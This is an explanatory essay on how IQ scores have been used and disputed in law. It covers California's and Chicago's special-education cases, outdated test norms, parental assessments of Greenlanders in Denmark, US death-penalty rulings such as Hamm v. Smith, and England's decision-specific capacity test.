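Peckham also relied on studies of how well scores predicted grades. In one, the correlation was 0.14 for 201 black children and 0.25 for 430 white children. In another, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.46. He reasoned that a test with weaker predictions for black children would misplace more of them. The second study supports him better than the first, where the difference could easily be chance given the sample sizes. Thorndike attributed the weaker correlations to a narrower spread in black children's scores, which lowers a correlation even when the test works equally well.

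### What Grady found in the questions

Grady distrusted the experts on both sides, so he read the tests himself and went through them question by question in his opinion. He complained that some of the lawyers had never read them. He found eight questions on the WISC and its revised edition that were biased or suspect, and one on the Stanford-Binet. One of these nine questions asked what a stomach does. A witness said that many poor black children answered "It growls", which was not on the list of correct answers. Another asked what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight. At the California trial, a witness had reported that black six- and seven-year-olds missed that question more than twice as often as white children.

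Grady thought that nine questions among hundreds could not explain a 15-point gap. Black children scored lower on average on every question, including mazes and arithmetic. If cultural bias were the whole cause, every question on separately written tests would have to be biased, which he found very hard to believe. He preferred the school board's explanation that poverty had deprived many children of early intellectual stimulation.

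His argument works against the idea that test writers included scattered pieces of white culture. It is weaker against causes that affect every question at once, such as poor schooling, unfamiliarity with tests, or the poverty he blamed. Reading questions is also an unreliable way to find bias, since a question that looks unfair may cause no trouble, and one that looks harmless may be unfairly hard for one group.

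Publishers now compare children from different groups who have the same total score and look for questions on which one group still does worse. This method is much better than a judge's impression, but it would miss a disadvantage that lowered performance equally on every question, because the total scores would fall too. Detecting such a disadvantage requires comparing scores with something outside the test, such as grades, as Peckham did.

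Neither judge had the evidence that would have settled the matter, because nobody had systematically studied how black and white children did on each test question. Whichever side had the burden of proof was therefore likely to lose. Peckham put that burden on the state, while Grady put it on the families.

### How much did the score decide?

Chicago argued that an IQ score was only one part of a long process that began with a teacher's concern and ended in a meeting with the parents. The families' statistician took a sample of 6,000 children whom the city's school psychologists had examined between 1973 and 1976:

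| IQ | Recommended for a special class | Placed in one |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | 81% | 54% |
| 60–64 | 88% | 62% |
| 65–69 | 88% | 56% |
| 70–74 | 78% | 48% |
| 75–79 | 46% | 32% |

Grady took this to show that a low score often did not lead to placement. But he noted that Chicago had more children who needed places than it had seats, so some of the gap between the two columns may reflect that shortage. The recommendations followed the score quite closely, falling steeply only above 75.

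California's figures give Chicago's argument some support. In 1970 the legislature lowered the cutoff to about 70, from between 75 and 85 depending on the district. If two groups' averages are 15 points apart and their scores follow normal curves, members of the lower-scoring group are about four times as likely to score under 80 and seven times as likely to score under 70. So if placement depended on scores alone, the lower cutoff should have raised the black share of enrolment. Enrolment fell by about two-thirds between 1968–69 and 1976–77, but on the state's figures the black share stayed near 25%.

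The state then stopped using IQ tests for these placements altogether in January 1975. In the twenty districts with most of California's black pupils, the black share of new placements fell from 50% to 46%. So the tests probably contributed to the disparity, but teachers and psychologists produced most of it without them.

### California's rule today

An appeals court partly upheld the ban in January 1984, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Larry P. v. Riles*. The court rejected Peckham's finding that the state had discriminated on purpose. Peckham widened the ban in 1986, and some black parents found that schools would not give their children a test that white children could take. They sued in 1988, complaining that the order denied their children a full assessment solely because of race, according to Education Week (1992). Peckham reversed himself in 1992, and the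 appeals court agreed with him two years later. The next day, the state education department announced that its own ban remained, Education Week (1994) reported.

The original injunction is still in force. California schools need the court's approval to use a standardised intelligence test to classify a black pupil as "educable mentally retarded" or the "substantial equivalent", according to *Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022), a memorandum that the state's education department last reviewed in August 2026. California abolished that category long ago, but the court has never held a hearing on what its equivalent would be, and nobody has used the procedure for getting a test approved. Schools can assess any child for learning disabilities without an IQ test.

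### Norms that go out of date

During the twentieth century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the last, so a person who took an old test was compared with a lower-scoring group. The political scientist James Flynn, after whom psychologists named the effect, found that white American children who averaged 100 against norms from 1972 averaged 108 against norms from 1947 and 1948.

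Suppose the population now averages 105 on an old test, with a standard deviation of 15. A cutoff of 70 is then 2.33 standard deviations below the average, and about 1% of people score below it. When the publisher tests a new sample and resets the average to 100, the same cutoff is only two standard deviations below the average, and about 2.3% score below it. In a district with 10,000 pupils, the number below the cutoff rises from about 100 to about 230, even though the pupils' abilities are the same.

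The example is close to what happened in American schools. The publisher had set the norms of one edition of the WISC in 1972 and those of the next, the WISC-III, in 1989. At about 0.3 points a year, that 17-year gap implies that scores would drop five points on the new edition. In 2003 the psychologists Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci published a study of special education records. The study was possible because American schools must reassess children in special education at least every three years. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* reports that, in their study, low-scoring children lost about five points on moving to the new edition and diagnoses of intellectual disability rose significantly. Similar children who took the old edition twice were less likely to receive the diagnosis.

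Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* describes the resulting cycle, in which diagnoses reach their lowest point near the end of a test's use and rise again when a harder test replaces it. National figures are consistent with this cycle. The number of pupils receiving services for mental retardation had been falling for twelve years, then began rising soon after the WISC-III came out in 1991. A child who would have scored 73 in 1990 might score 68 in 1992 and enter a special class, or qualify for help that an older brother with the same ability had missed.

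The main American professional body for intellectual disability recommends subtracting 0.3 points for each year since a test's norms were set, and lawyers in death penalty cases often ask for this correction. But the rise in scores that it corrects for may be slowing. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, compared old and new Wechsler tests and found a rise of only 1.2 points a decade. Their samples were small, with 186 people aged 16 to 90 and 98 sixteen-year-olds, and the result does not apply to younger children. They also cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which scores had risen among the most able and fallen by 4.9 points among those scoring below 70. If that is right, subtracting the average rise from a low scorer's result could move it in the wrong direction.

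### Greenlandic parents in Denmark

Danish municipalities use a parental competence assessment (FKU in Danish) when they consider taking a child into care. A psychologist interviews the parents and may give them personality and cognitive tests. For years, psychologists used the same methods on parents from Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom with its own language. The Danish Institute for Human Rights warned that tests not adapted to Greenlanders could make capable parents look incapable.

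In November 2024, officials took Keira Alexandra Kronvold's daughter from her about two hours after the birth. Kronvold says her assessment included questions about who Mother Teresa was and how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. After protests in Greenland and Denmark, the government announced in January 2025 that it would end the use of these tests on Greenlandic families, and a ban took effect that May. Municipalities can still use them on other parents.

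The government also promised to review earlier removals. The BBC reported that by October 2025 officials had reviewed ten cases involving the tests and had not returned any of the children. This doesn't show that the tests were right or that they made no difference, because the files also contained other evidence and a new review has to consider the ties a child has formed over years with a foster family. Schools in California could move wrongly placed pupils back to ordinary classes, though they seldom did, but returning a child to a parent cannot restore the early years they missed together.

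Translated questions and Greenlandic norms would have made the comparison fairer, but they would not have shown that the answers had much to do with looking after a baby. A Danish mother, too, may be an excellent parent without knowing who Mother Teresa was.

### Mistaking a summary for a thing in the head

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists can summarise this overlap in a single factor called *g*, for general ability, and a full-scale IQ is a rough estimate of it. Reifying the number means going from "these scores tend to rise together" to "each person has an amount of something called intelligence, and the test measures it". A cost-of-living index is a similar kind of summary. It is real enough to use in setting wages, but people don't think of it as an object separate from the prices it summarises.

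The Flynn effect shows the problem with taking IQ scores literally. If scores rose three points a decade for a century, the average American of the 1920s would score about 70 today, and half the country would have been at or below the modern cutoff. Those people ran farms and businesses, and it is far more likely that they lacked practice with the kind of problem on the tests than that they lacked intelligence. The gains also varied across different parts of the tests. *To g or Not to g?* followed 1,187 children through three editions of the WISC and found that gains on each part were not proportional to how strongly that part reflected *g*, as they should have been if the rise were simply growth in one underlying quantity.

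None of this proves that *g* is meaningless, since the overlap between tests is among the best-established findings in psychology and may well have biological causes. But a school that treats the total score as the child's intelligence has little reason to look further. A California special education director testified that there was "a magic" in the IQ score, which teachers treated as a final piece of data. A state study of pupils' files in San Francisco supports this testimony. IQ scores appeared in 46 of 47 files, but only 23 contained a request for information on adaptive functioning, or how the child managed in daily life.

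A child with normal intelligence can get a low total score, as happened to Barbara and Angela, the two girls who brought the Chicago case. Both had problems with perception and spent several years in classes for the retarded. They scored in the normal range on the parts of the test that did not depend on perception. Grady concluded that a psychologist who had read the separate results properly would not have sent them to those classes.

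### The scientific case for testing

IQ tests are among the most reliable instruments psychologists have, and few interviews or teachers' ratings are nearly as reliable. Winter and colleagues give the current Wechsler adult scale a reliability of 0.97, which means a standard error of measurement of about 2.6 points. When 201 people took it twice, about a month apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93.

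The scores also predict school grades and job performance. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association put the correlation at about 0.5 for grades and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for measures of job performance. It found no sign that the tests were biased against black Americans as predictors. This seriously challenges Peckham's finding, which depended on a handful of studies of young children, but does not fully refute it. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in grades, and Peckham was asking about black children with very low scores, whom researchers had hardly studied.

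Defenders of the tests also ask what would replace them. Chicago's psychologists feared that without a score they would have to rely on largely subjective judgements, and California's experience after 1975 suggests that such judgements did little to protect black children. Binet had used a test to spare a seven-year-old the label of idiot, and the black parents who sued California in 1988 wanted their children to have the same chance.

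Another argument is that a low average score may accurately reflect harm done to a group of children. If poor schools have held them back, a test that shows this gives their parents evidence, and banning the test makes the harm easier to ignore. This argument is right within limits, and Grady's explanation of the gap is consistent with it. It supports using scores to find out which children need better teaching, but gives schools no reason to teach those children less.

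### What a better test would fix

New norms fix the problem of outdated ones, and publishers could make the sudden drops in scores smaller by updating norms more often. Checking each question and comparing the test's predictions for different groups would supply much of the evidence that both judges lacked. Proper translation would help people who take a test in their second language.

The cutoff causes other difficulties because it is set relative to other children's scores. If every child in a country learned twice as much, the next set of norms would still put about 2.3% of them below 70. A score below 70 shows that a pupil ranks near the bottom, but someone still has to decide how much ability a pupil needs for ordinary lessons.

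With a cutoff of 70, a small measurement error can also change the result for many people. About 2.2% of the population score between 67 and 73, nearly as many as score below 70. A more reliable test narrows the range of scores where an error could change the result, but cannot eliminate it.

Even with a perfect test, California's special classes would have harmed children. Wilson Riles, the official whom the families sued, had estimated in 1969 that disadvantaged black children learned about 0.7 as much in a year as white middle-class children. At that rate, a child is three years behind after ten years of school. An accurate test would identify that child, and the state would move him to a class that spent less time on reading and arithmetic. He would fall further behind, and the next test would seem to confirm that he belonged there. If the same score had brought him an extra reading teacher,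 a wrong result would have cost the school some money but done him little harm.

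## How does an IQ score decide who may be executed?

Since 2002, American states have not been allowed to execute people with intellectual disability, which courts then called mental retardation. A defendant usually needs an IQ score of around 70 or below to help prove the disability. A prosecutor seeking execution therefore needs the defendant's score to be high, whereas the officials who wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck needed hers to be low. The defendant has a strong incentive to do badly on the test.

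### Atkins v. Virginia

Daryl Atkins and a friend abducted and robbed a US airman, Eric Nesbitt, and Atkins shot him eight times. At the sentencing hearing, one psychologist put Atkins's IQ at 59 and called him mildly retarded. Another thought his intelligence was at least average, and the jury sentenced him to death.

Under a 1989 ruling, juries could treat intellectual disability as a reason for mercy but did not have to. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) summarises the Court's reasons. In 1989, only two states with the death penalty had exempted such people. Sixteen more had done so by 2002, and none had repealed its exemption. The Court also thought that people with intellectual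 disability were less to blame for their crimes, because their disability limits their reasoning and self-control, and less likely to be deterred by the threat of execution.

The Court left it to the states to define the disability, but it cited clinical definitions with three parts: intellectual functioning well below average, serious limits in adaptive functioning (managing daily life), and the appearance of both before age 18. Alabama's courts adopted this definition and specified an IQ of 70 or below for the first part. The defendant has to prove all three parts.

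### Hall, Moore and the Texas stereotypes

Florida applied its IQ cutoff of 70 so strictly that a prisoner who had always scored above it could not present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores, ranging from 71 to 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Florida had to take account of the standard error of measurement. On most IQ tests the 95% confidence interval extends about five points either side of the score, so a score of 75 is compatible with a long-run average of 70. The Court called intellectual disability "a condition, not a number" and held that a prisoner whose score falls within this margin of error must be able to present evidence of how he functions in daily life.

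This ruling entitles a defendant with a borderline IQ score to have more evidence heard, but he still has to prove that he is disabled.

Bobby Moore killed someone during an attempted robbery in Texas in 1980. In 2014 a Texas judge found him intellectually disabled, relying on six IQ scores with an average of 70.66. The state's highest criminal court rejected five of his seven scores as unreliable and kept only a 74 and a 78. It reasoned that Moore had probably been depressed or not trying hard when he scored 74, so his real ability must lie in the upper part of that score's range. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a score of 74 gave a range of 69 to 79, and that the state court could not narrow it by guessing how Moore felt during the test.

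The Texas court had also been judging adaptive functioning by seven questions it had devised in 2004, including whether the defendant could lie effectively in his own interest and whether his crime had required planning. When it introduced them, the court suggested that most Texans might agree that Lennie, the childlike farmhand in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, should be exempt from execution. In Moore's case, the court treated the fact that he had mowed lawns and played pool for money as evidence against him.

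A standard based on Lennie excludes most of the people it is supposed to protect, since most people with intellectual disability have a mild form and can do many ordinary things. The Supreme Court called the assumption that they can't a lay stereotype and told Texas to follow clinical standards, which look mainly at what a person can't do. Texas already used those standards to diagnose intellectual disability for other purposes. The Texas court ruled against Moore a second time, and in 2019 the Supreme Court declared that he was intellectually disabled.

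### Joseph Smith's five scores

In 1997, two days after Joseph Clifton Smith left custody for burglary, he and a friend lured Durk Van Dam to an isolated spot in Alabama to rob him. They beat Van Dam and attacked him with a power saw, and he died of his injuries. The jury at Smith's trial voted 11 to 1 for death. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) cover almost three decades of his case and five IQ tests.

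Smith scored 75 and 74 at school, where officials classed him as "educable mentally retarded", the category at issue in the California schools case. He scored 72 in 1998, before his sentencing. For a federal hearing years later, his own expert tested him at 78 and the state's expert at 74. All five scores were above 70, but the 72 had a standard error of 3 points, which gave it a range of 69 to 75.

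The federal trial judge called it a "close case" and turned to the evidence about Smith's life. Smith had done badly at school, struggled to live independently, and had trouble buying groceries and keeping a bank account. But he read at an eleventh-grade level, which his own expert admitted was inconsistent with intellectual disability. The judge doubted some of the state expert's testimony because the expert had contradicted it in other cases. In 2021 the judge found that Smith was intellectually disabled and could not be executed.

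An appeals court upheld this in 2023. It held that Smith had to show only that the bottom of the range around his lowest score was 70 or less. The Supreme Court asked it to clarify whether that was its reasoning, and in 2024 the appeals court answered that it had considered all the evidence together. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide how judges should treat several scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case in one sentence without deciding the question. The vote was 5 to 4, according to *Hamm v. Smith Explained* by The Arc, a disability organisation that had filed a brief in the case. The lower court's ruling stands, so Alabama cannot execute Smith.

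### Clinical judgement or a statistical rule?

Only two of the five justices in the majority gave reasons. Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Court should not choose a method that nobody had tried at the hearing. The three experts there had each formed a clinical opinion from all five of Smith's scores and other evidence, and none had averaged the scores, taken the median or calculated a composite. Alabama now wanted courts to combine the scores, but it proposed more than one way to do so and accepted that experts had not agreed on one. Sotomayor found no legislature or appeals court that had adopted such a rule.

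She also defended the trial judge's approach. Under psychologists' handbooks, a clinician may look at the range around each score and then use judgement to interpret the scores together. According to the standard psychiatric manual, someone who scores above 70 may have such severe problems in daily life that he functions like someone with a lower score.

In the main dissent, Samuel Alito wrote that Smith had to prove an IQ of 70 or below and that only test scores and statistics could prove it. He read *Hall* as allowing a cutoff of 70 as long as courts account for measurement error, and *Moore* as forbidding judges to adjust an IQ estimate because of facts about the defendant. He argued that courts could not lower Smith's estimate because he had trouble with groceries if they could not raise Moore's because he was depressed on the day of the test.

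Alito had good reason to criticise the appeals court's 2023 decision. Within a range of 69 to 75, a true score of 69 is less likely than one of 72, because values near the edge fit the measured score less well. He imagined a defendant who took a test every year at school, scoring between the 80s and 100 eleven times and 71 once. Under the 2023 decision, that one score would require a court to consider evidence about his daily life. But the appeals court had dropped this rule by 2024, and Smith's own scores were all between 72 and 78, with no high ones to outweigh the low. Chief Justice John Roberts and Neil Gorsuch joined the dissent except for the part that analysed how the lower courts had treated Smith's scores.

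The two sides mainly disagree about whether the IQ score is itself what must be proved or only evidence of intellectual functioning. Alabama's definition, "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)", supports both readings. Alito in effect treats the words in brackets as the definition, which makes Smith's bank account irrelevant to this part of the test. Sotomayor starts from the words before the brackets, and an expert on intellectual functioning would want to know how a man with a score of 74 manages day to day.

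A footnote in Alito's own opinion makes his position harder to defend. He wrote that IQ scales are mathematical constructs, so "there is no such thing as a 'real' IQ". A person does have a "true" IQ in the statistical sense, which is the average he would get if he could take a test over and over, each time independently. It makes sense to estimate that average, but a court that knew Smith's exactly would still have to decide whether such scores make him disabled. Smith also took several different tests, and his long-run average may differ between them.

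Alito's best argument is about fairness between defendants. Without a rule, he wrote, these cases become battles of experts, and the lower courts had admitted that Smith's fate largely came down to which expert the judge believed. Smith's lawyers had counted at least 43 cases since *Hall* that involved several scores. Yet Alito would have let courts use any reasonable method, including an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster, so two prisoners with identical scores could still get different results.

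Clarence Thomas joined Alito but also argued, alone, that the Court should overrule *Atkins*. English common law spared only "idiots" who could not tell good from evil. The Court has put their IQ at around 25, close to the limit Terman set for the same word in 1916. Smith knew right from wrong, and Thomas thought it degrading to treat mildly disabled adults as if they could not have known better. His objection is about blame, so no method of combining scores could answer it. The Court assumed in *Atkins* that someone who knows an act is wrong can still be less to blame for it if he is less able to foresee its consequences or control himself.

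People who accept this still disagree about which evidence bears on blame. Alito thought details such as whether a man cooked his own food were remote from the question. In a brief to the Court, the law professor Katie Kronick (2025) argued instead that adaptive functioning matters most for culpability. A record of how a man has handled money, work and other people over many years seems at least as good a guide to what went through his mind during a robbery as an IQ test, though neither shows it directly.

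### Turning five scores into one

The result depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the range around the lowest score | 69 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 |
| Median | 74 |
| Mean | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

In its brief to the Court, the American Psychological Association (2025) rejects the mean, and also the practice of simply picking the highest or lowest score. It accepts a composite, which treats the separate tests as parts of one big test. The formula, as Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simple Averaging*, set it out, comes to this when every test has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

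composite = 100 + 15 × (sum of the scores' distances from 100) / (standard deviation of that sum)

Smith's distances are −25, −26, −28, −22 and −26, which add up to −127. The standard deviation of the sum depends on how closely the tests agree. For five tests that all correlate at 0.8, it is

15 × √(5 + 20 × 0.8) = 15 × √21 = 68.7

where 5 is the number of tests and 20 is twice the number of pairs. The composite is therefore 100 − 15 × 127/68.7 = 72.3.

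The composite score is lower than the mean because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. Most people who score in the mid-70s on one test do somewhat better on another, so five-test averages cluster closer to 100 than single scores do. About 4.5% of people would score below 74.6 on a single test, but only about 3.2% would average below 74.6 over five. The composite is 72.3 because about 3.2% of people would score below that on a single test. The American Psychological Association compares this to a decathlon, in which an athlete who comes second to last in every event will probably finish last overall.

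Few people account for the correlations between tests when they combine scores. Weber and colleagues asked 75 people, nearly all of them psychology students, to combine scores of 115, 130 and 145 on three tests that correlated at 0.5. The right answer was 137. Fifty-eight gave the plain average of 130, and nobody mentioned the correlations. Averaging made the gifted client in this example look less unusual, and in a capital case it makes a low-scoring defendant look more able than he is.

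Sotomayor made a similar point, that a person whose scores are all near the cutoff may have a true score below them. Following a brief by disability specialists, she attributed this to regression to the mean. But that term normally describes extreme results moving back towards the average, which would imply a true score above the measured ones. The better explanation is that it is rare to score low on every test.

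Alabama told the Court that no average, median or composite could put Smith's score at 70 or below, according to The Washington Times (2025). For the composite, this is true unless the tests correlate below about 0.65, which is unlikely. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Alabama, found published correlations of 0.88 and 0.90 for two pairs of the tests Smith took. It calculated composites of 73.3 for his three older scores and 75.7 for the two newer ones. The American Psychological Association objected that the foundation had wrongly assumed a perfect correlation between two sittings of the same test. The assumption is wrong, but using a correlation of 0.9 instead changes the older composite by only about a third of a point.

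A composite also has a margin of error, though it is smaller than a single score's. If each test has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of Smith's composite is about 1.5. If the tests correlate at 0.8, the composite's 95% range is 69.4 to 75.2. If they correlate at 0.9, the composite rises to 73.5 and the range becomes 70.8 to 76.3. Alito would let a court reject a claim on the scores alone if the composite's range stayed above 70. Under that rule, a court could reject Smith's claim on the scores alone if the correlations were 0.9, but not if they were 0.8. The foundation could find no published correlations between his older and newer tests.

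### Errors that more tests can't remove

Several tests give a better estimate than one because random errors, such as those from lucky guesses or poor sleep, partly cancel. If five tests each have an independent standard error of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points. But averaging does not remove a flaw that all five share. If every score is 3 points too high, the average is too, and its smaller standard error makes the wrong figure look more certain. In *Hall*, the Court said that even consistent scores are not conclusive, because a test may be flawed or examiners may have given it badly each time.

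Outdated norms are a shared flaw of this kind. They can make a score overestimate someone's intelligence, although Alito, quoting a psychiatrist, wrote that there is "no reason why" a score would do so. The usual correction is to subtract 0.3 points for each year since the test was normed.

The justices did not discuss this correction, though it could have mattered a great deal to Smith. He scored 72 in 1998 on a test whose manual dated from 1981, and the publisher had released a new edition in 1997. At 0.3 points a year, the 17-year gap is worth about 5 points, which would lower that score to 67. His school tests, from 1979 and 1982, used norms from 1972, so those scores would fall by 2 and 3 points. Assuming correlations of 0.8 between the tests, these three corrections lower his composite from 72.3 to about 70.1. Taking one point off either of the newer scores would put it below 70.

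Psychologists disagree about whether courts should correct IQ scores for the rise in average scores over time. An *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022), filed for the Florida prisoner Tavares Wright, reprints both sides of the debate. Leigh Hagan and colleagues argued in 2008 and 2010 that adjusting scores was not standard practice and that courts should not start with capital cases. Jack Fletcher and colleagues replied that scores should be corrected. The opponents have a point, since the rise may be slower now and different among low scorers. But a court that makes no correction is treating the rise as zero. Two men of equal ability could then get different sentences because one of them took an older edition of the test.

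### Adding points for race

Some prosecution experts have instead raised the IQ scores of black or Hispanic defendants, on the ground that the tests underestimate people from these groups. They call these changes "ethnic adjustments". Adding five points to a score of 68 moves a defendant from below the cutoff to above it, though still within the margin of error. Adding ten would put him at 78, where a court might not consider how he functions in daily life.

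This argument draws on the one black families made when they sued California over special classes, that the tests were unfair to black children. Doubting a low score would have kept those children in ordinary lessons, but in a death penalty case it can lead to an execution.

The adjustment is also bad reasoning about an individual, because an average gap between groups doesn't show that any particular man's score is too low, or by how much. If poverty and poor schooling have held back his ability, and not just his score, the added points describe the man he might have been with a better childhood, while *Atkins* is about how well the actual defendant could reason and control himself.

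A California law passed in 2020 bars courts from changing an intelligence test result in a capital case because of the defendant's race, ethnicity, national origin or socioeconomic status. The state also restricts IQ tests for black schoolchildren because it distrusts low scores, but it forbids experts to raise the low scores of black defendants. The two rules are consistent if both are meant to keep an unreliable score from harming the person tested.

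### George Denkowski's evaluations

Evidence of adaptive functioning can be manipulated too. Evaluators usually ask relatives and friends what the defendant could do, such as pay rent, read a menu or fill in a job application. George Denkowski, a Fort Worth psychologist who often testified for prosecutors in Texas, reasonably objected that these people don't want the defendant to die and so make him sound less capable than he is. He gave the questionnaire to the prisoner instead.

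He also discounted missing skills if he thought the defendant's background explained them. In a 2008 article, he wrote that someone from a poor family might never have learned to use a thermometer because nobody around him valued it. The main professional body for intellectual disability warned against his methods in its 2010 manual, saying they lacked firm evidence. One specialist, Marc Tassé, said he knew of no other forensic psychologist who worked this way.

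The Texas Tribune's *Psychologist Reprimanded in Death Penalty Cases* (2011) reports that the psychologist Denkowski found Steven Butler, who had shot a store clerk, fit for execution even though earlier IQ tests had put him well below average. Denkowski also set aside accounts from family and friends, who said that Butler could not follow the rules of basketball and needed others to read menus to him. In Daniel Plata's case, a judge ruled in 2007 that the court must disregard Denkowski's testing and scoring because they contained "fatal errors". Plata's sentence was changed to life imprisonment the next year.

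Psychologists and defence lawyers complained about Denkowski to the state licensing board in 2009. In April 2011 he accepted a reprimand, paid $5,500 and agreed never to evaluate intellectual disability in a criminal case again. He admitted no wrongdoing. His lawyer said that the board had no specific rules for such evaluations, so he had used his best clinical judgement.

That defence is awkward for Sotomayor's side of the argument in *Hamm v. Smith*, because a method based on clinical judgement depends on the clinician who applies it. A statistical rule would have limited what Denkowski could do with Butler's IQ scores, but it would not have stopped him from dismissing the evidence about menus and basketball, which belongs to a separate part of the definition. In Plata's case, the protection came from other experts who could check Denkowski's work against published standards, and from a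 judge willing to listen to them.

A clause in the settlement barred prisoners from citing it in their appeals. Texas's highest criminal court still sent the cases of Butler and another prisoner, John Matamoros, back to the lower courts to reexamine the evidence (Texas Tribune, 2012). When Denkowski was reprimanded, fourteen men he had examined were on death row, and Texas had already executed two others.

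## What has disability law put in place of the score?

In American capital cases, a claim of intellectual disability still starts from an IQ score, even though courts must also consider adaptive functioning. The law on everyday decisions has moved further away from scores. In England and Wales, a court asks whether someone can make a particular decision, such as whether to move house, and need not classify the person by general mental ability. A United Nations committee objects even to this approach and argues that no one should lose the right to decide because of a test of mental ability.

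### One decision at a time

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone starts with the presumption that they can decide for themselves. Anyone who disputes this has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. Officials must first have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they can't treat an unwise decision as proof of inability. A person lacks capacity for a decision if he or she cannot do one of four things:

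1. understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice;
2. retain it, though a short time is enough;
3. use or weigh it in deciding;
4. communicate the decision by any means.

A person who can understand an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as understanding the information. The inability to decide must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so someone who chooses badly only out of stubbornness keeps the right to choose. If a person lacks capacity, someone else decides in their best interests, except on a few matters such as marriage and sex, where nobody can consent for another adult.

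Psychologists still give tests, but the results are only evidence. In *King v The Wright Roofing Company Ltd* (2020), a High Court case, Kevin King, a roofer who had fallen about 40 feet onto concrete, scored mostly in the low or low average range on tests of intellect, memory and planning. The judge noted that these results did not rule out capacity to run his lawsuit and manage his money, and the psychologist who gave the tests thought the case borderline. Both King and his solicitors had an interest in the answer. King thought the professionals were living off his claim and wanted to settle directly with the insurers. His solicitors, who argued that he lacked capacity, feared he would accept too little.

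Suppose Alan has a brain injury and £200,000 in compensation, and must choose between a shared house and a flat near his sister. *Relevant Information for Different Categories of Decisions* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2024) lists what English judges have said a person needs to understand to make this choice. Alan should know roughly what each place and its area are like, who would live with him, what care he would get and whether he could see his family. He should also know that living somewhere is different from visiting, and that somebody has to pay the rent, but he doesn't need to understand what either place costs. If he can keep these facts in mind long enough to say that he would accept a smaller room to be near his sister, he can decide, even if his social worker prefers the shared house.

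A salesman then offers Alan an investment that ties up his money for five years and may lose value. Alan can repeat both facts. But when his adviser asks what he would live on, he says he would take the money out whenever he needed it. He gives the same answer after several explanations with diagrams. He isn't using the information, and if his brain injury is the reason, he lacks capacity for this decision. He may still be able to pay his bills. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) draws this distinction between managing a small income and managing a large award of damages. Alan's IQ score would have been the same for the flat and the investment.

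A real case had a similar outcome. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, pre-nuptial agreements and knowledge of your own assets* describes a man, PBM, whose father had injected him with insulin when he was a year old, damaging his brain. By the final hearing, everyone agreed that he could marry and, with legal advice, sign a prenuptial agreement, but that he could not manage his property in general. The judge called the agreement a one-off event and managing property "a continuum". An interim court order in May 2018 had already stopped PBM from marrying that June, as he had planned.

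### When decisions overlap

Judges can't always separate decisions so neatly. The Court of Protection's *Lancashire County Council v BC & Anor* (2026) concerned an intelligent woman in her early thirties who had won a university place. An IQ cutoff would not have restricted any of her rights. She was autistic and had complex post-traumatic stress disorder, and after an overdose in 2024 she moved into a care home. She wanted to leave by May 2026 and eventually live with her partner again.

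Everyone agreed that BC could manage her money but not make decisions about her care. A psychiatrist thought she could choose where to live if every home on offer met her care needs. Mr Justice Poole disagreed, because choosing a home also means choosing who is there and what help is available. Since BC couldn't decide those things safely, he wrote, any choice of residence "would be illusory". He thought it unhelpful to record that she could judge whether a garden suited her dogs, though he wanted carers to take her view on that seriously.

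He did narrow another finding, on contact with other people. The parties had agreed that BC lacked capacity to decide about such contact, but he limited the finding to contact that raised concerns about her safety, so she could still decide to go into a shop. He also found that she could decide to have sex with her partner, even though she couldn't yet decide about contact with him in general.

Other psychiatrists, assessing BC for a different purpose, had concluded that she could decide whether to stay in the care home for treatment. There is no standard error to show how far two competent assessors are likely to differ. The Act's test is less precise than an IQ test but more relevant, which is probably a good tradeoff, since even a precise IQ score would have been almost no help in judging whether BC would be safe at home. But the test leaves a lot to the assessor's discretion, and southern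 registrars used their discretion over voting tests to exclude people they had already decided to exclude. BC at least had lawyers, and the judge published his reasons and made only interim findings of incapacity.

### The case against any test

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to act on them, for example by selling a house. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. The committee held that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity. Its comments interpret the treaty and do not bind national courts.

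The committee rejected three grounds for removing a person's right to decide: a diagnosis (which an IQ cutoff in effect relies on), a decision that looks harmful, and an inability to understand and weigh information. It called tests of the third kind functional. The English test and Virginia's new rule on who can vote are both functional. The committee objected that officials apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rest on the assumption that someone can accurately assess "the inner-workings of the human mind".

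The English Act does have the weakness described in the first objection. If two people are equally unable to weigh the risks of an investment, only the one with an impairment can lose the right to decide. Poole made a related point about sex, observing that people also decide badly when drunk, yet nobody calls them generally incapable. Parliament could delete the reference to impairment, but disabled people would presumably still fail the test more often, and the committee objects to discriminatory effects as well as wording. The change would also let courts overrule many people who now make their own mistakes.

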